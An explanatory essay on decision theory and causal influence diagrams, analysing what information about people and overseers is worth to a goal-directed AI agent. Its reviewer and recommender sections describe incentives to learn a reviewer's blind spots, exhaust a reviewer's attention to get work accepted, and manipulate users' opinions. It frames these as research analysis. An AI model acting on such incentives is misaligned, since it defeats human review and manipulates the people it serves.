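# What information about people and overseers is worth to an AI agent whose goal depends on them

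## Goals that depend on people, and how information is valued

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over a series of steps, gathering information, choosing an action and adjusting to the results. Some goals, such as proving a theorem, don't require anyone else's consent, but many do. A sale needs a buyer, a building project needs a permit, and a bill needs votes. These are world-influencing goals, whose success depends on changing what people, institutions or other parts of the world do.

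When an agent's goal depends on people, a fact about a person can be as useful to it as a fact about a price or a machine. The agent may therefore gain by studying people even if its designers, hoping to avoid trouble, built it to gather information only as far as it expects the information to help with its task. Since the 1960s, decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has had a way to calculate this gain, which can be large, small or zero.

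The agent must persuade some of these people, such as buyers, officials or legislators. Others are overseers, meaning people, institutions or automated systems that check, score, approve or correct the agent, or can stop it. A manager who reviews the agent's drafts is an overseer, and so is a grader, usually an automated system, that scores its output in training or testing. Knowing its buyers well may help an agent sell more, while knowing its overseers well may help it get work past a check meant to catch its mistakes. The roles sometimes coincide, since an agent in training that seeks a high score has to satisfy the grader.

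### The value of information

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns a fact before acting than if it acts without it. Write X for the fact, a for an action and U for the payoff:

VoI(X) = E[ max over a of E(U | a, X) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

The left-hand term is the expected payoff of an agent that sees X and then picks the best action given its value, averaged over X's possible values. The right-hand term is the expected payoff of the best single action chosen without seeing X. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give about the smallest possible case. An agent earns 1 for matching a random bit and 0 otherwise. If it sees the bit, it earns 1; if not, no strategy averages more than 0.5, so seeing the bit is worth 0.5.

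Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, developed the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966), which he and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He objected that the information theory used in communications engineering is based only on probabilities. Two equally improbable events carry the same amount of information in that theory, even if one is financial ruin and the other is an unusual meal.

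Howard's own example already depended on a fact about other people. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which lies anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which lies anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add 1/96. Learning the lowest rival bid would double the expected profit by adding 27/96, which is 27 times as much, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. The rival's bid is worth more because a company that knows it can decide whether to win the contract, whereas a company that knows just its own cost can only avoid winning at a loss.

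Learning both facts adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so the value of one fact can depend on which others the agent has. Howard also used the value of perfect information, where the agent learns the fact with certainty, as an upper limit, so no accountant's study of the company's cost could be worth more than 1/96.

Decision analysts measure the benefit of information as an increase in expected utility or as the most a buyer should pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that, across different problems with the same utility function, the two measures are guaranteed to rank sources the same way only when the decision-maker is risk-neutral. The examples below assume risk neutrality, so the choice of measure doesn't affect them.

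Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) applied the concept to AI systems in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They define an agent as having an incentive to observe a fact exactly when the fact has positive value of information. They also show how to identify the possible incentives from a causal influence diagram, a graph of the agent's decisions, its objective and the facts around them. In their running example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake and has the user's fitness as its objective. The right intake depends on how active the user is, so the system has an incentive to find that out. It cannot measure activity directly, but a step count from a fitness tracker is a useful stand-in. An estimate of walking distance computed from that step count adds nothing once the system has the count itself. The incentive to observe the user follows from the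 fitness objective alone.

An incentive in this sense is a claim about what would pay. Whether an actual system acts on it is a separate, empirical matter.

### Exploring for a task and exploring out of curiosity

Task-relative exploration means gathering information only as far as it should improve performance on a given task. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) apply this principle to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. They treat information as only a means to reward, so the agent has to weigh what it gives up to gain each bit against the reward that bit brings. The agent can also choose how much to learn. In *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) treat every exploring agent as learning about some target, and a target that takes less information to identify may come with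 some loss of performance. For example, an agent seeking a permit could try to learn an official's whole outlook, or only which of two arguments works better on that official. The narrower target takes far less study and may work almost as well for getting the permit.

Curiosity, in the technical sense, is a reward for novelty or learning in its own right. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) recounts that early formulations rewarded the agent for observations that its own model had failed to predict. Such an agent can get stuck on pure noise, because noise never becomes predictable. Later designs therefore reward learning progress, the rate at which prediction errors shrink. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a similar shift in cognitive science, toward the view that people seem to find reducing uncertainty quickly more rewarding than encountering uncertainty itself.

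Neither version ties the reward to the task. *CURIO* (2026), which gives a language model a curiosity bonus token by token, includes the caveat that a large prediction error does not show that the model will improve on the task. *CDE* (2025) caps a similar bonus at a fraction of the task reward, to discourage the model from sacrificing answer quality for novelty. Systems commonly combine curiosity and task rewards in this way, so the purely task-relative agent is somewhat idealised, though it is useful for isolating what the task alone rewards.

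The distinction between surprise-seeking and task-relative agents matters here because people are hard to predict. A surprise-seeking agent could keep studying an official whose moods vary from day to day, even long after the official had granted the permit it needed. A task-relative agent would have no reason to continue. However, it is more restrained only about facts that make no difference to its task, so it would still have a reason to study the official's moods if they affected the permit decision.

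### Probing, modelling and surveillance

Some ways of studying people are much more intrusive than others. Probing is acting on a person or system to learn from the response. A polite question is a probe, and so is a deliberately flawed draft that an agent submits to see whether a reviewer catches the flaw. Modelling is predicting what a person or system believes, wants or will do, which an agent can do without contact. Surveillance is collecting information about people by watching them or searching records, without asking them.

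In the formula, modelling supplies the probabilities, while probing and surveillance supply the observations. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into language-model agents that handle vague requests. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, simulates the possible answers to a candidate question, and estimates how well it could act after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty representing the user's time and effort. In one task, the agent sees five rounds of a person's past flight choices and has to predict the next one, so a record of behaviour, a model of the person's taste and a direct question all inform the same prediction. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, tested with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

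The cost term represents a burden on the user rather than the agent, and Dong and colleagues subtract it because they decided that the user's effort should count. Without it, every question of positive value would be worth asking. A cost term that covers only effort can also be too low for surveillance, because it leaves out the loss of privacy for the person being observed, who spends no effort.

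An agent can learn what a user wants by acting as well as by asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) assigns a value of information to both, since a user who corrects a wrong action reveals what they wanted. Asking can also be useful when it teaches the agent little about anyone. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists authorization among the things an answer can change, alongside the agent's beliefs and the value of its later actions. A question to an overseer may be worth asking just because a "yes" permits the next step.

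### A worked example: the permit

Suppose an agent needs a permit worth 100 to its client, and a single official decides whether to grant it. The official is equally likely to be either of two types, for example one who cares about jobs or one who cares about noise. A pitch that fits the official's type succeeds 90% of the time, and a pitch meant for the other type succeeds 30% of the time. A general pitch that appeals to both types succeeds 65% of the time with either.

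An agent that knows nothing about this official could guess the official's type and tailor the pitch to it, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60. The general pitch brings 65, so the agent sends that instead. If the agent knew the type for certain, it would send the matching pitch and expect 90. Perfect information about the type is therefore worth 90 − 65 = 25, which is the most that an interview, a dossier or a search of the official's past rulings could be worth as a guide to the type.

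Most sources are imperfect. If a signal identifies the correct type with probability q, an agent that follows it expects 90q + 30(1 − q), or 30 + 60q. This is better than the general pitch only when q exceeds 35/60, about 58%.

| What the agent learns about the type | Payoff if it tailors the pitch | Value when the general pitch succeeds 65% of the time | Value when the general pitch succeeds 85% of the time |
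|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | – | – |
| Signal right 55% of the time | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal right 60% of the time | 66 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal right 80% of the time | 78 | 13 | 0 |
| The type, with certainty | 90 | 25 | 5 |

The signal that is right 55% of the time carries information, since it moves the agent's belief from 50% to 55%, but it is worth nothing because the agent would send the general pitch either way. Information has value only if it could change the action. An agent that starts out 90% sure of the type would send the matching pitch at once and expect 84, so certainty would add only 6. The signal that is right 80% of the time would add nothing for this agent, because the original pitch would still be the best choice after a contrary reading.

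Current language models follow this rule only loosely. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 43 planning tasks in which a human or simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. A solver computes what each fact is worth to the plan, and the tasks pair facts that matter with look-alikes that do not. In a task with two vehicles, for instance, the best plan changes if the agent learns that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not if it learns that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the look-alikes. On a scale where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 an unworkable one, even the best model's initial plan had a loss of 0.60 when it had to ask for the facts, compared with 0.03 when it was given all of them.

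One limit of these results is that Tang and colleagues value a fact by the worst-case loss from not knowing it, rather than by expected payoff. They also describe the work as ongoing. Another limit is that the facts are mostly things people know about vehicles, prices and rules, so the tasks test how well agents question people more than how well agents study them.

If a refused applicant can try for the permit once more, and each outcome depends only on the pitch and the official's type, probing becomes worthwhile. The best plan that opens with the general pitch repeats it after a refusal and succeeds 87.75% of the time. Opening with the pitch for one type has a lower chance of success on the first attempt, 60% rather than 65%, but a refusal raises the probability that the official is the other type to 87.5%. An agent that then switches pitches succeeds 93% of the time overall. It accepts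 the lower initial chance partly because a refusal would reveal information about the official, even though its objective doesn't reward curiosity.

Now suppose the agent has learned enough about permits in general that its general pitch succeeds 85% of the time. The value of perfect information about the official falls from 25 to 5, and a signal has to be right about 92% of the time to be worth anything. Good general knowledge lowers the value of facts about an individual because it narrows the gap between the best action for everyone and the best action for this person. The effect is weaker if the same expertise also improves the tailored pitches. If a fitting pitch never failed, perfect information would be worth 15 instead of 5.

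The same arithmetic applies to overseers, at least while they do not react to the agent's interest in them. If an agent's ordinary work passes review 95% of the time, knowing more about the reviewer can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, whereas the gain may be as much as 50 points if the work passes half the time.

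## Which facts about people have value: results from decision theory

Howard's formula gives the value of a fact for specific probabilities and payoffs. Other results in decision theory hold whatever those numbers are. Some concern whether free information can do harm, and how much of it an agent needs before it helps. Others use only the structure of a decision to show which facts about people could help.

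### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected payoff of a lone agent that maximises expected utility. Ramsey (1990) had proved the same result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* before he died in 1930, but the note was not published until sixty years later.

Let a* be the best action for an agent that does not know the fact X, and suppose X turns out to have the value x. Since a* is still available,

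max over a of E(U | a, x) ≥ E(U | a*, x)

Multiplying both sides by the probability of x, and adding up over all the values X could take, gives

Σ P(x) · [ max over a of E(U | a, x) ] ≥ Σ P(x) · E(U | a*, x) = E(U | a*)

The value of information is the left side minus the right side, so it is at least zero. It is more than zero if X might take a value that would make another action strictly better than a*.

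In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the informed agent to a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state instead of one for the whole country. The tailored scheme does at least as well in every state, and therefore overall. In the permit example, an agent that reads the official's file can still send the general pitch if nothing in the file suggests a better one.

The proof assumes that getting the information takes no money or time and means missing no other opportunities. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalisation, which means that when it learns x, it adopts the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition that x is true. The values of X must exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent must learn which of them holds. Looking must not change anything that the payoff depends on, or the last equality in the proof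 fails.

That last assumption is doubtful when the fact concerns a person. An official who notices the agent investigating their past may turn against the application, a kind of reaction that game theory covers. Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the general conclusion is clearly false without its presuppositions.

Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample in which nobody reacts. An unmarked clock has one hand and 60 possible positions, and an observer can judge the position only to within one place on either side. Two bets are available for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, the observer should buy neither, because each has a 50% chance of winning. If the hand is at 53, however, looking leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the observer buys the "even" bet and loses. The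 observer would buy the losing bet at every other position too, and so does better by not looking. Looking hurts because the possible observations overlap and the observer cannot tell exactly which one they have had.

Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of perception is open to dispute. It also seems to matter less for a software agent that stores its observations word for word, since it can check exactly what it received. Poor updating is a more practical worry. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to faults such as forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value. In the permit example, an agent that trusts a profile of the official too much, and follows it even though it is right only 55% of the time, has an expected value of 63, compared with 65 if it ignored the profile.

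An agent that meets the assumptions never expects to do worse by knowing a fact about a person, if getting the fact has no downside. It chooses not to study people only if studying them has a downside or if the facts could not change what it does.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Good's theorem allows information to have exactly zero value, and small amounts often do. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984, in a seemingly general model, that the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that since free information never hurts, any useful information must therefore bring increasing returns over some range.

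Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that when an agent has only a few actions worth considering, each action is best for a whole region of beliefs. If the agent's belief starts well inside a region, information that moves it only slightly does not change the agent's choice and is therefore worthless.

In the permit example, the general pitch is best as long as the agent's probability that the official cares about jobs is between about 42% and 58%. The agent starts at 50%, and the signal that was right 55% of the time was worth nothing because it couldn't move that probability out of this range. Above about 58% accuracy, every further five points add 3 to a signal's value. If the agent had started at 58%, even a very weak signal would have been worth something.

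Studying an official only a little may therefore be useless to an agent, even when studying the same official thoroughly would be very useful. If the agent has the resources for thorough study, it has little reason to stop halfway.

However, as Radner and Stiglitz pointed out, the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far the agent's beliefs move on average. If the agent gets the most useful source available for each amount, the value of information has no increasing returns, and even the first small amount is worth something. If the agent instead gets the least useful source for each amount, the first small amount is worth nothing for almost every starting belief.

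In the permit example, the worthless 55% signal removes about 0.007 bits of uncertainty about the official's type. A search with a 0.7% chance of finding a memo that settles the type for certain also removes 0.007 bits on average, but it is worth about 0.18 because the agent changes its pitch when the search succeeds. An agent can therefore gain from searching for a decisive document it will probably not find, even when weak evidence about everyone is worthless to it.

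*A Tight Sufficient Condition for Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition under which the first small amount of information is worthless to every decision-maker. The condition concerns only the source of information, not what the decision-maker wants.

### Drawing a decision as a graph

Causal influence diagrams, such as the one behind the calorie example, represent a decision without numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws each choice, each fact and each part of the objective as a node. An arrow between two nodes means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a fact to a decision also means that the agent sees the fact before choosing. The arrows cannot form a loop.

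In a diagram of the permit example, the pitch is the decision and the ruling is the objective. The pitch and the official's type both affect the ruling, so each has an arrow to it. If the agent has read the official's past rulings, they are another node, with an arrow from the official's type and an arrow to the pitch.

The test for valuable facts uses d-separation, a rule for reading off the graph whether learning one fact could reveal anything about another, given what the agent already knows. It follows paths through the graph, in either direction along the arrows, and looks at each node in the middle of a path:

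- In a chain, A affects B and B affects C. An official's priorities affect a ruling, which affects a newspaper story. Information passes along the chain unless the agent already knows B. Once it has read the ruling, the priorities reveal nothing more about the story.
- In a fork, B affects both A and C. The same priorities affect last year's rulings and this year's. Again, information passes unless the agent knows B.
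- In a collider, A and C both affect B. A weak application and a bad mood can each lead to a refusal. Here information passes only if the agent knows B or something that B affects. Application quality and mood may be unrelated in general, but once the agent hears that a strong application failed, a bad mood becomes more likely.

A path is open if information passes through every node along it. Two nodes are d-separated if no path between them is open, and d-connected otherwise.

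### The test for a single decision

Let D be the decision, Pa(D) the facts the agent sees before making it, and U(D) the parts of the objective that D can affect. X is a fact that D does not affect. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove that X has positive value of information under some choice of probabilities and payoffs if and only if

not ( X ⊥ U(D) | ( {D} ∪ Pa(D) ) ∖ {X} )

The symbol ⊥ stands for d-separation, and the bar for "given". In words, X must be d-connected to a part of the objective that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything the agent sees except X. The 2021 paper states the test slightly differently, by first adding an arrow from X to D. The original graph admits positive value of information for X if and only if X is a "requisite" observation in the new graph, meaning it meets the same d-connection condition there.

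Earlier researchers had shown that a fact which fails this test is always worthless. The 2021 paper adds what it describes as the first correct proof of the converse, that any fact which passes has positive value in at least one decision with the same graph. No test that uses only the graph can therefore correctly rule out more facts.

The 2019 paper also gives a way to apply the test by hand. The analyst marks the decision and everything the agent sees except X, follows the arrows forward from the decision to the objective, and from there tries to reach X by going backward. The route back may turn forward at any unmarked node, but it may turn backward again only at a marked one, and it may not pass straight through a marked node.

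Everitt, Carey and their co-authors use the example of a content recommender that chooses posts with the objective of getting clicks. Before choosing, the system sees a model based on the user's original opinions. Those opinions and the posts both affect the user's opinions after reading. Clicks depend on the posts and on these later opinions, so the diagram has a path from the choice of posts to clicks through the user's later opinions.

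The test for the original opinions starts by marking the posts and the model. A path runs back from clicks through the later opinions to the original ones without crossing a marked node, so knowing the original opinions can have value even though the system already has an estimate of them. The test does not apply to the later opinions, because the system affects them and cannot see them before it chooses.

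In the redesigned version, the objective is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The posts still change the user's later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the objective. Tracing the arrows back from predicted clicks leads only to the posts and the model, which are both marked. The user's original opinions therefore have no value to the system beyond what the model contains, whatever the numbers. Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the model must predict the clicks of the user as they originally were, without including the effects of earlier posts. One way to achieve this is to train the model on posts offered individually.

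A fact about a person can have value to an agent even if the agent's act does not affect it. The permit pitch doesn't change what type of official reads it, but knowing the type can be worth 25. Knowing the user's activity level in the calorie example can also have value, though the agent's act does not affect that level.

### A reviewer who can reject the work

Suppose an agent writes a report for a client, and a reviewer can reject it. The client's requirements determine how good the report is, and they also affect the reviewer's standards. The reviewer also has blind spots, such as never checking the footnotes. The verdict depends on the report, the standards and the blind spots.

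If the agent's objective is acceptance, going back from the verdict leads directly to both the standards and the blind spots, so either can have value. If the objective is quality, regardless of the verdict, the result depends on what the agent already knows:

| Agent's objective | What the agent has seen | Reviewer's standards | Reviewer's blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The client's requirements | Can have value | Can have value |
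| Quality | The client's requirements | No value | No value |
| Quality | Neither the requirements nor any earlier verdict | Can have value | No value |
| Quality | The reviewer's verdict on an earlier draft, but not the requirements | Can have value | Can have value |

An agent that aims at quality but does not know the requirements can learn about them from the reviewer's standards. Knowing the reviewer's blind spots is still worthless to it, because the only path from the blind spots to the requirements runs through the verdict, a collider the agent has not seen. That path opens once the agent has seen a verdict on an earlier draft. For example, approval of the footnotes means little if the reviewer never reads them, so an agent that wants the footnotes to be right would benefit from knowing that the reviewer skips them.

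An agent that looks for a reviewer's blind spots may be trying to evade the review, or it may be working out how much to trust the feedback. The investigation can look the same in both cases, although the two motives lead to different behaviour later.

The case where quality alone matters also depends on the report reaching the client whatever the verdict. If a rejected report never reaches the client, and the agent's objective counts only the good that the report does for the client, the verdict is on the path to the objective again. Knowing the blind spots can then have value because it can help the agent get the report through. The same is true of most goals that involve influencing the world when an overseer can stop the work.

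### Several decisions

Agents usually make more than one decision, and a fact that is useless for one may help with a later one. van Merwijk and colleagues extend the test to such cases. In a soluble graph with an arrow from a fact X to a decision D, X has strictly positive value for D under some choice of probabilities and payoffs if and only if that arrow remains in the graph's minimal d-reduction.

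The minimal d-reduction is what remains after one deletes every useless arrow into a decision. For each decision D, an arrow from X is useless if

X ⊥ U(D) | ( {D} ∪ Pa(D) ) ∖ {X}

This is the reverse of the single-decision condition. Deleting one arrow can make another useless, so one repeats the check until no more arrows can be deleted. The order of deletion does not affect the result.

For example, suppose an agent sends an official a pitch on Monday and a follow-up on Tuesday, and remembers everything in between. On Monday it notices a receptionist's mood, which also affects the tone of an email it reads on Tuesday. Neither the mood nor the tone reveals anything about the official, so one can delete their arrows into Tuesday's decision. This removes the path from the mood through Tuesday's follow-up to the official's ruling, which had made the mood seem relevant to Monday's pitch. Since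 the mood no longer connects to the ruling, its arrow into Monday's decision can be deleted too.

A graph is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each does not depend on the rules the agent followed for earlier ones. The graph is always soluble if the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations, and it can be soluble even if the agent forgets some of them. To test a fact the agent does not yet see, one adds an arrow from the fact to the decision, provided the graph remains soluble. The theorem excludes memories of the agent's own past decisions, which can pass the test and still be worthless, because an agent that settled its first move in advance does not need to look it up.

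Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the result to a model in which a person suggests an action at each step and an AI system then chooses what to do. The suggestions can have positive value because the system can learn about its reward from them. The same is true if the person's actions also affect the world directly, as in an assistance game, where the system and the person share an objective that only the person knows at the start.

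For graphs that are not soluble, researchers do not yet have a complete test of which facts can have value. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) shows that many facts the strongest existing test cannot rule out can have value. This gap matters in practice because an agent that loses its notes between sessions may face a decision problem whose graph is not soluble.

### Knowing, responding and controlling

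An agent can gain from knowing a fact without gaining from changing it. It can also respond to a fact that it has no reason to look up. The 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey and their co-authors separately defines the incentives to know a fact, to change it and to respond to it, and gives a test for each, again for a single decision.

A response incentive on X exists if every optimal policy responds to X, so that in some situation a change in X would change the decision. A graph admits one if and only if deleting the useless arrows into the decision leaves a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, from X to the decision. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if the agent's choice affects its expected objective by affecting X. A graph admits one if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the objective.

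The paper distinguishes the value of knowing a fact from the incentive to respond to it, using the example of a system that predicts students' university grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. If the system has the student's school, learning the student's race would add nothing, so race has no value of information. But the system still responds to race, since a student of a different race might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. If the designers hide the school, this response incentive disappears, but race now has value of information, and the system would use it if it had access to it. Withholding a proxy for a personal fact can therefore make the fact itself worth seeking.

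Designers sometimes want an AI system to respond to people. For instance, a system should respond to its shutdown button, and the 2021 paper treats a response incentive as desirable in that case. An incentive to control people is more worrying. In the clicks version of the recommender, the path from posts to clicks runs through the user's later opinions, so the system may gain by changing them, perhaps because emotional users are easier to predict. It has no control incentive on the original opinions because it cannot affect them, although knowing them may help it choose how to change the later ones. If the objective is predicted clicks instead, the system no longer has a control incentive on the later opinions.

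Even so, the posts may change the opinions as a side effect. Carey's thesis defines impact incentives to include both such side effects and influence that helps the agent reach its objective.

In the reviewer example, the graph shows that an agent seeking acceptance has a control incentive on the verdict. This is harmless if the agent influences the verdict by writing a better report. But if the report's length can also tire the reviewer, a second path runs from the report through the reviewer's attention to the verdict, and the agent has an incentive to control that attention too. The analysis reveals this second incentive only if whoever drew the graph included the reviewer's attention as a node.

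A designer can remove a system's incentive to control people without removing its incentive to know about them. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that earns reward for correctly predicting something like next week's share price. People who read its answer trade on it, so the system can gain by issuing a self-fulfilling prophecy. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin to decide whether anyone reads the answer. If people read it, the reward is zero, and if nobody does, the system is rewarded for accuracy. The system then cannot gain by influencing traders. However, when nobody reads the answer, traders' beliefs still affect the share price, which affects the reward, so those beliefs still pass the test for value of information.

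Wanting to know a fact can also give an agent an incentive to improve how that fact is measured. In the calorie example, the system would gain from better software in the fitness tracker, because a more accurate step count would lead to better advice. By the same reasoning, an agent that gains from knowing about people gains from better ways to observe them, such as longer forms or more detailed logs.

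The 2019 paper describes two things an agent may do in practice when it cannot see a valuable fact. It may infer the fact from what it does see, as the calorie system infers activity from steps. Or, if the real world offers options that the diagram leaves out, it may find a way to look, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. When the fact is about a person, the first is modelling and the second is surveillance. Both can satisfy the same incentive, and the graph does not show which the agent will use.

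### What a graph leaves undetermined

A graph can show that a fact is worthless, but not that it is worth much. In the permit example, certainty about the official's type is worth 25 if the general pitch succeeds 65% of the time and 5 if it succeeds 85% of the time, yet the graph is the same. If the general pitch succeeds at least as often as a matching one, which succeeds 90% of the time, knowing the type is worth nothing, although the type still passes the test.

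Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the graphs can overestimate incentives in this way. They suggested that such cases might be rare, by analogy with a theorem that if a graph permits two facts to be statistically dependent, they are dependent under almost all probabilities. This analogy seems too optimistic for the value of information. The type is worthless at every success rate of the general pitch from 90% to 100%, not just at isolated values. The thresholds that make small amounts of information worthless also make it easy for a fact to be relevant to the outcome without affecting the choice.

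The result also depends on drawing the right graph. Designers often know the agent's inputs and objective, because they chose them, but they may not know how a reviewer's habits affect a verdict. A missing arrow can make a valuable fact look worthless. These graphs are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, and an agent's incentives may depend as much on its beliefs about the world as on the world itself.

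The main limitation of the theorems is that they describe optimal agents. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. Carey's thesis contains worked examples but no experiments on AI systems. A trained system may overlook a valuable fact about its reviewer because nothing in training led it to look, or it may keep collecting facts that no longer help.

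## Whether the value runs out when goals are long-running or broad

The permit example so far has had one official and at most two applications, but many goals last much longer or involve far more people. A builder may need permits every year from a dozen offices, and a campaign may need votes in every district. If the value of studying people levels off as goals grow, even an ambitious agent will eventually know as much about them as it can use. Otherwise, it will always have a reason to study them further.

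### Why a good learner may stop learning

Information cannot be worth more than the payoff it could add. The general pitch already brings 65 out of a possible 100, so knowing everything about the official and the office is worth at most 35 for a single application. Knowing only the official's type is worth 25.

When the work repeats, this ceiling rises with the number of rounds, but the agent may stop learning well below it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can choose between prices without knowing how readily customers will buy at each. The seller learns from every sale or lost sale, but Rothschild showed that even a seller who stays in business forever and follows the best possible policy may settle permanently on the wrong price. A run of bad luck can make the better price look so poor that testing it again would cost more than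 the seller expects to gain. Easley and Kiefer (1988) extended the finding to much wider ranges of choices.

These results assume that the seller cares less about later rounds. Economists express this with a discount factor γ, so that each round counts γ times as much as the one before. A factor of 0.9 also describes an agent that cares equally about every round but whose work has a 10% chance of ending after each one.

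The permit example contains a similar trap. Suppose the general pitch succeeds 85% of the time with either type of official, and the agent can learn the type only from rulings. The agent learns nothing about the type from the general pitch, because both types grant it equally often. It can learn only by trying a tailored pitch, which at even odds brings 60 instead of 85, or 25 less in that round. Even if a single ruling revealed the type with certainty, the agent would gain only 5 in each later round, which is worth 5γ/(1 − γ) today. This is less than 25 unless γ exceeds about 0.83. A less patient agent is therefore right to keep sending the general pitch forever, even though it will never learn the official's type.

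In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found a rule for solving a large class of such problems. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options and learns more about an option only by picking it. An option's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment per round that the agent would value as much as trying the option with the freedom to quit. The best policy is to pick the option with the highest index every round.

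For example, suppose a new permit office will bring either 90 or 30 on every application, with equal probability, and the first application reveals which. Its average is 60. Its index λ satisfies

λ = (1 − γ) × 60 + γ × (½ × 90 + ½ × λ)

because the agent gets 60 on average in the first round and afterwards either stays for 90 or leaves for λ. The index is 70 at a discount factor of 0.5, about 85 at 0.9 and about 89 at 0.99. A patient agent therefore gives up more to find out about the new office, but never so much that the index passes 90. If a familiar office already brings 88, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 never tries the new one.

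In Rothschild's model, customers keep the same habits throughout, and Gittins's rule requires each option to stay the same while the agent pursues others, but people often change in the meantime.

### The permit, applied for again and again

Now suppose the agent applies to the same official every round, using the original general pitch, which succeeds 65% of the time. It learns nothing from the rulings, perhaps because they go straight to the client. It can look up the official's type once, before the first application.

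If the type never changes, the look adds 25 in every round:

25 + 25γ + 25γ² + … = 25 / (1 − γ)

If a fact is worth 25 each time the agent uses it, its total discounted value is 250 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 2,500 at 0.99. A longer horizon gives the agent more chances to use the fact without making it harder to get. A dossier that costs 100 is therefore not worth buying for one application but is well worth buying for a long series.

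But officials retire, and their successors may have other priorities. Suppose each round ends with a 10% chance that a new official takes over, who is equally likely to be either type. After t rounds, the original official is still in place with probability 0.9^t, so the agent's information is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^t. A pitch tailored to the recorded type then brings 60 + 30 × 0.9^t, which is 30 × 0.9^t − 5 more than the general pitch.

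| Round | Chance that the recorded type is still right | Gain over the general pitch | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 95% | 22.0 | 47 |
| 5 | 83% | 14.7 | 98 |
| 10 | 69% | 6.6 | 145 |
| 18 | 58% | 0.003 | 165 |
| 19 and later | under 58% | 0 | 165 |

From the nineteenth round on, the agent does better to go back to the general pitch. Without any discounting, the 18 useful rounds add up to

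30 × (1 − 0.9^18) / (1 − 0.9) − 5 × 18 ≈ 255 − 90 = 165

One look is therefore worth at most about 165, whether the applications continue for 18 rounds or 18,000.

The value of a single look runs out, but the agent has reason to look again for as long as the goal lasts and the officials keep changing. If each look subtracts 20 from the agent's payoff, the best long-run schedule is to look every fourth round, for an average net gain of about 15.8 per round. If a look subtracts less than 3, the agent should look every round, which is close to continuous surveillance.

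A look is worth much less to an agent with more general competence. An agent whose general pitch succeeds 85% of the time gains 5 from a look in the first round, 2 in the second and nothing after that. It would stop looking if it had to give up 7 or more for a look, while the less competent agent would give up as much as 165.

The assumption that the agent learns nothing from the rulings also matters a lot. If the type never changes, an agent that sees every ruling can send the pitch for whichever type currently seems more likely. Over any number of rounds, it can expect to lose less than 100 in total compared with an agent that knew the type from the start. A look worth 2,500 to an agent that never sees a ruling is therefore worth less than 100 to this one. This agent still learns the official's type, but it does so through its ordinary work.

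Broader goals involve more people rather than more rounds. If the agent deals with 40 officials whose types are unrelated, one fact about each official is worth 25 per round. If all 40 take their priorities from one minister, a single fact about the minister is worth 1,000 per round. A broader goal can therefore spread the agent's interest over many people or concentrate it on a few influential ones.

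Prediction also gets harder as the number of people grows. *Look Back* (2026) describes experiments in which several artificial agents each earn a reward that depends partly on what the others do, so adding agents makes it harder for each to tell what its own action achieved. An ordinary world model, a learned predictor of how the environment behaves, has to predict everyone else's contribution. A counterfactual model estimates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and can take the others' observed contributions as given. The agents learned the counterfactual model more easily, even in large groups. If this carries over to people, an agent with a broad goal may gain more from records of what people did than from better theories of what they will do. This is only a tentative conclusion, because the experiments are far simpler than any office or electorate.

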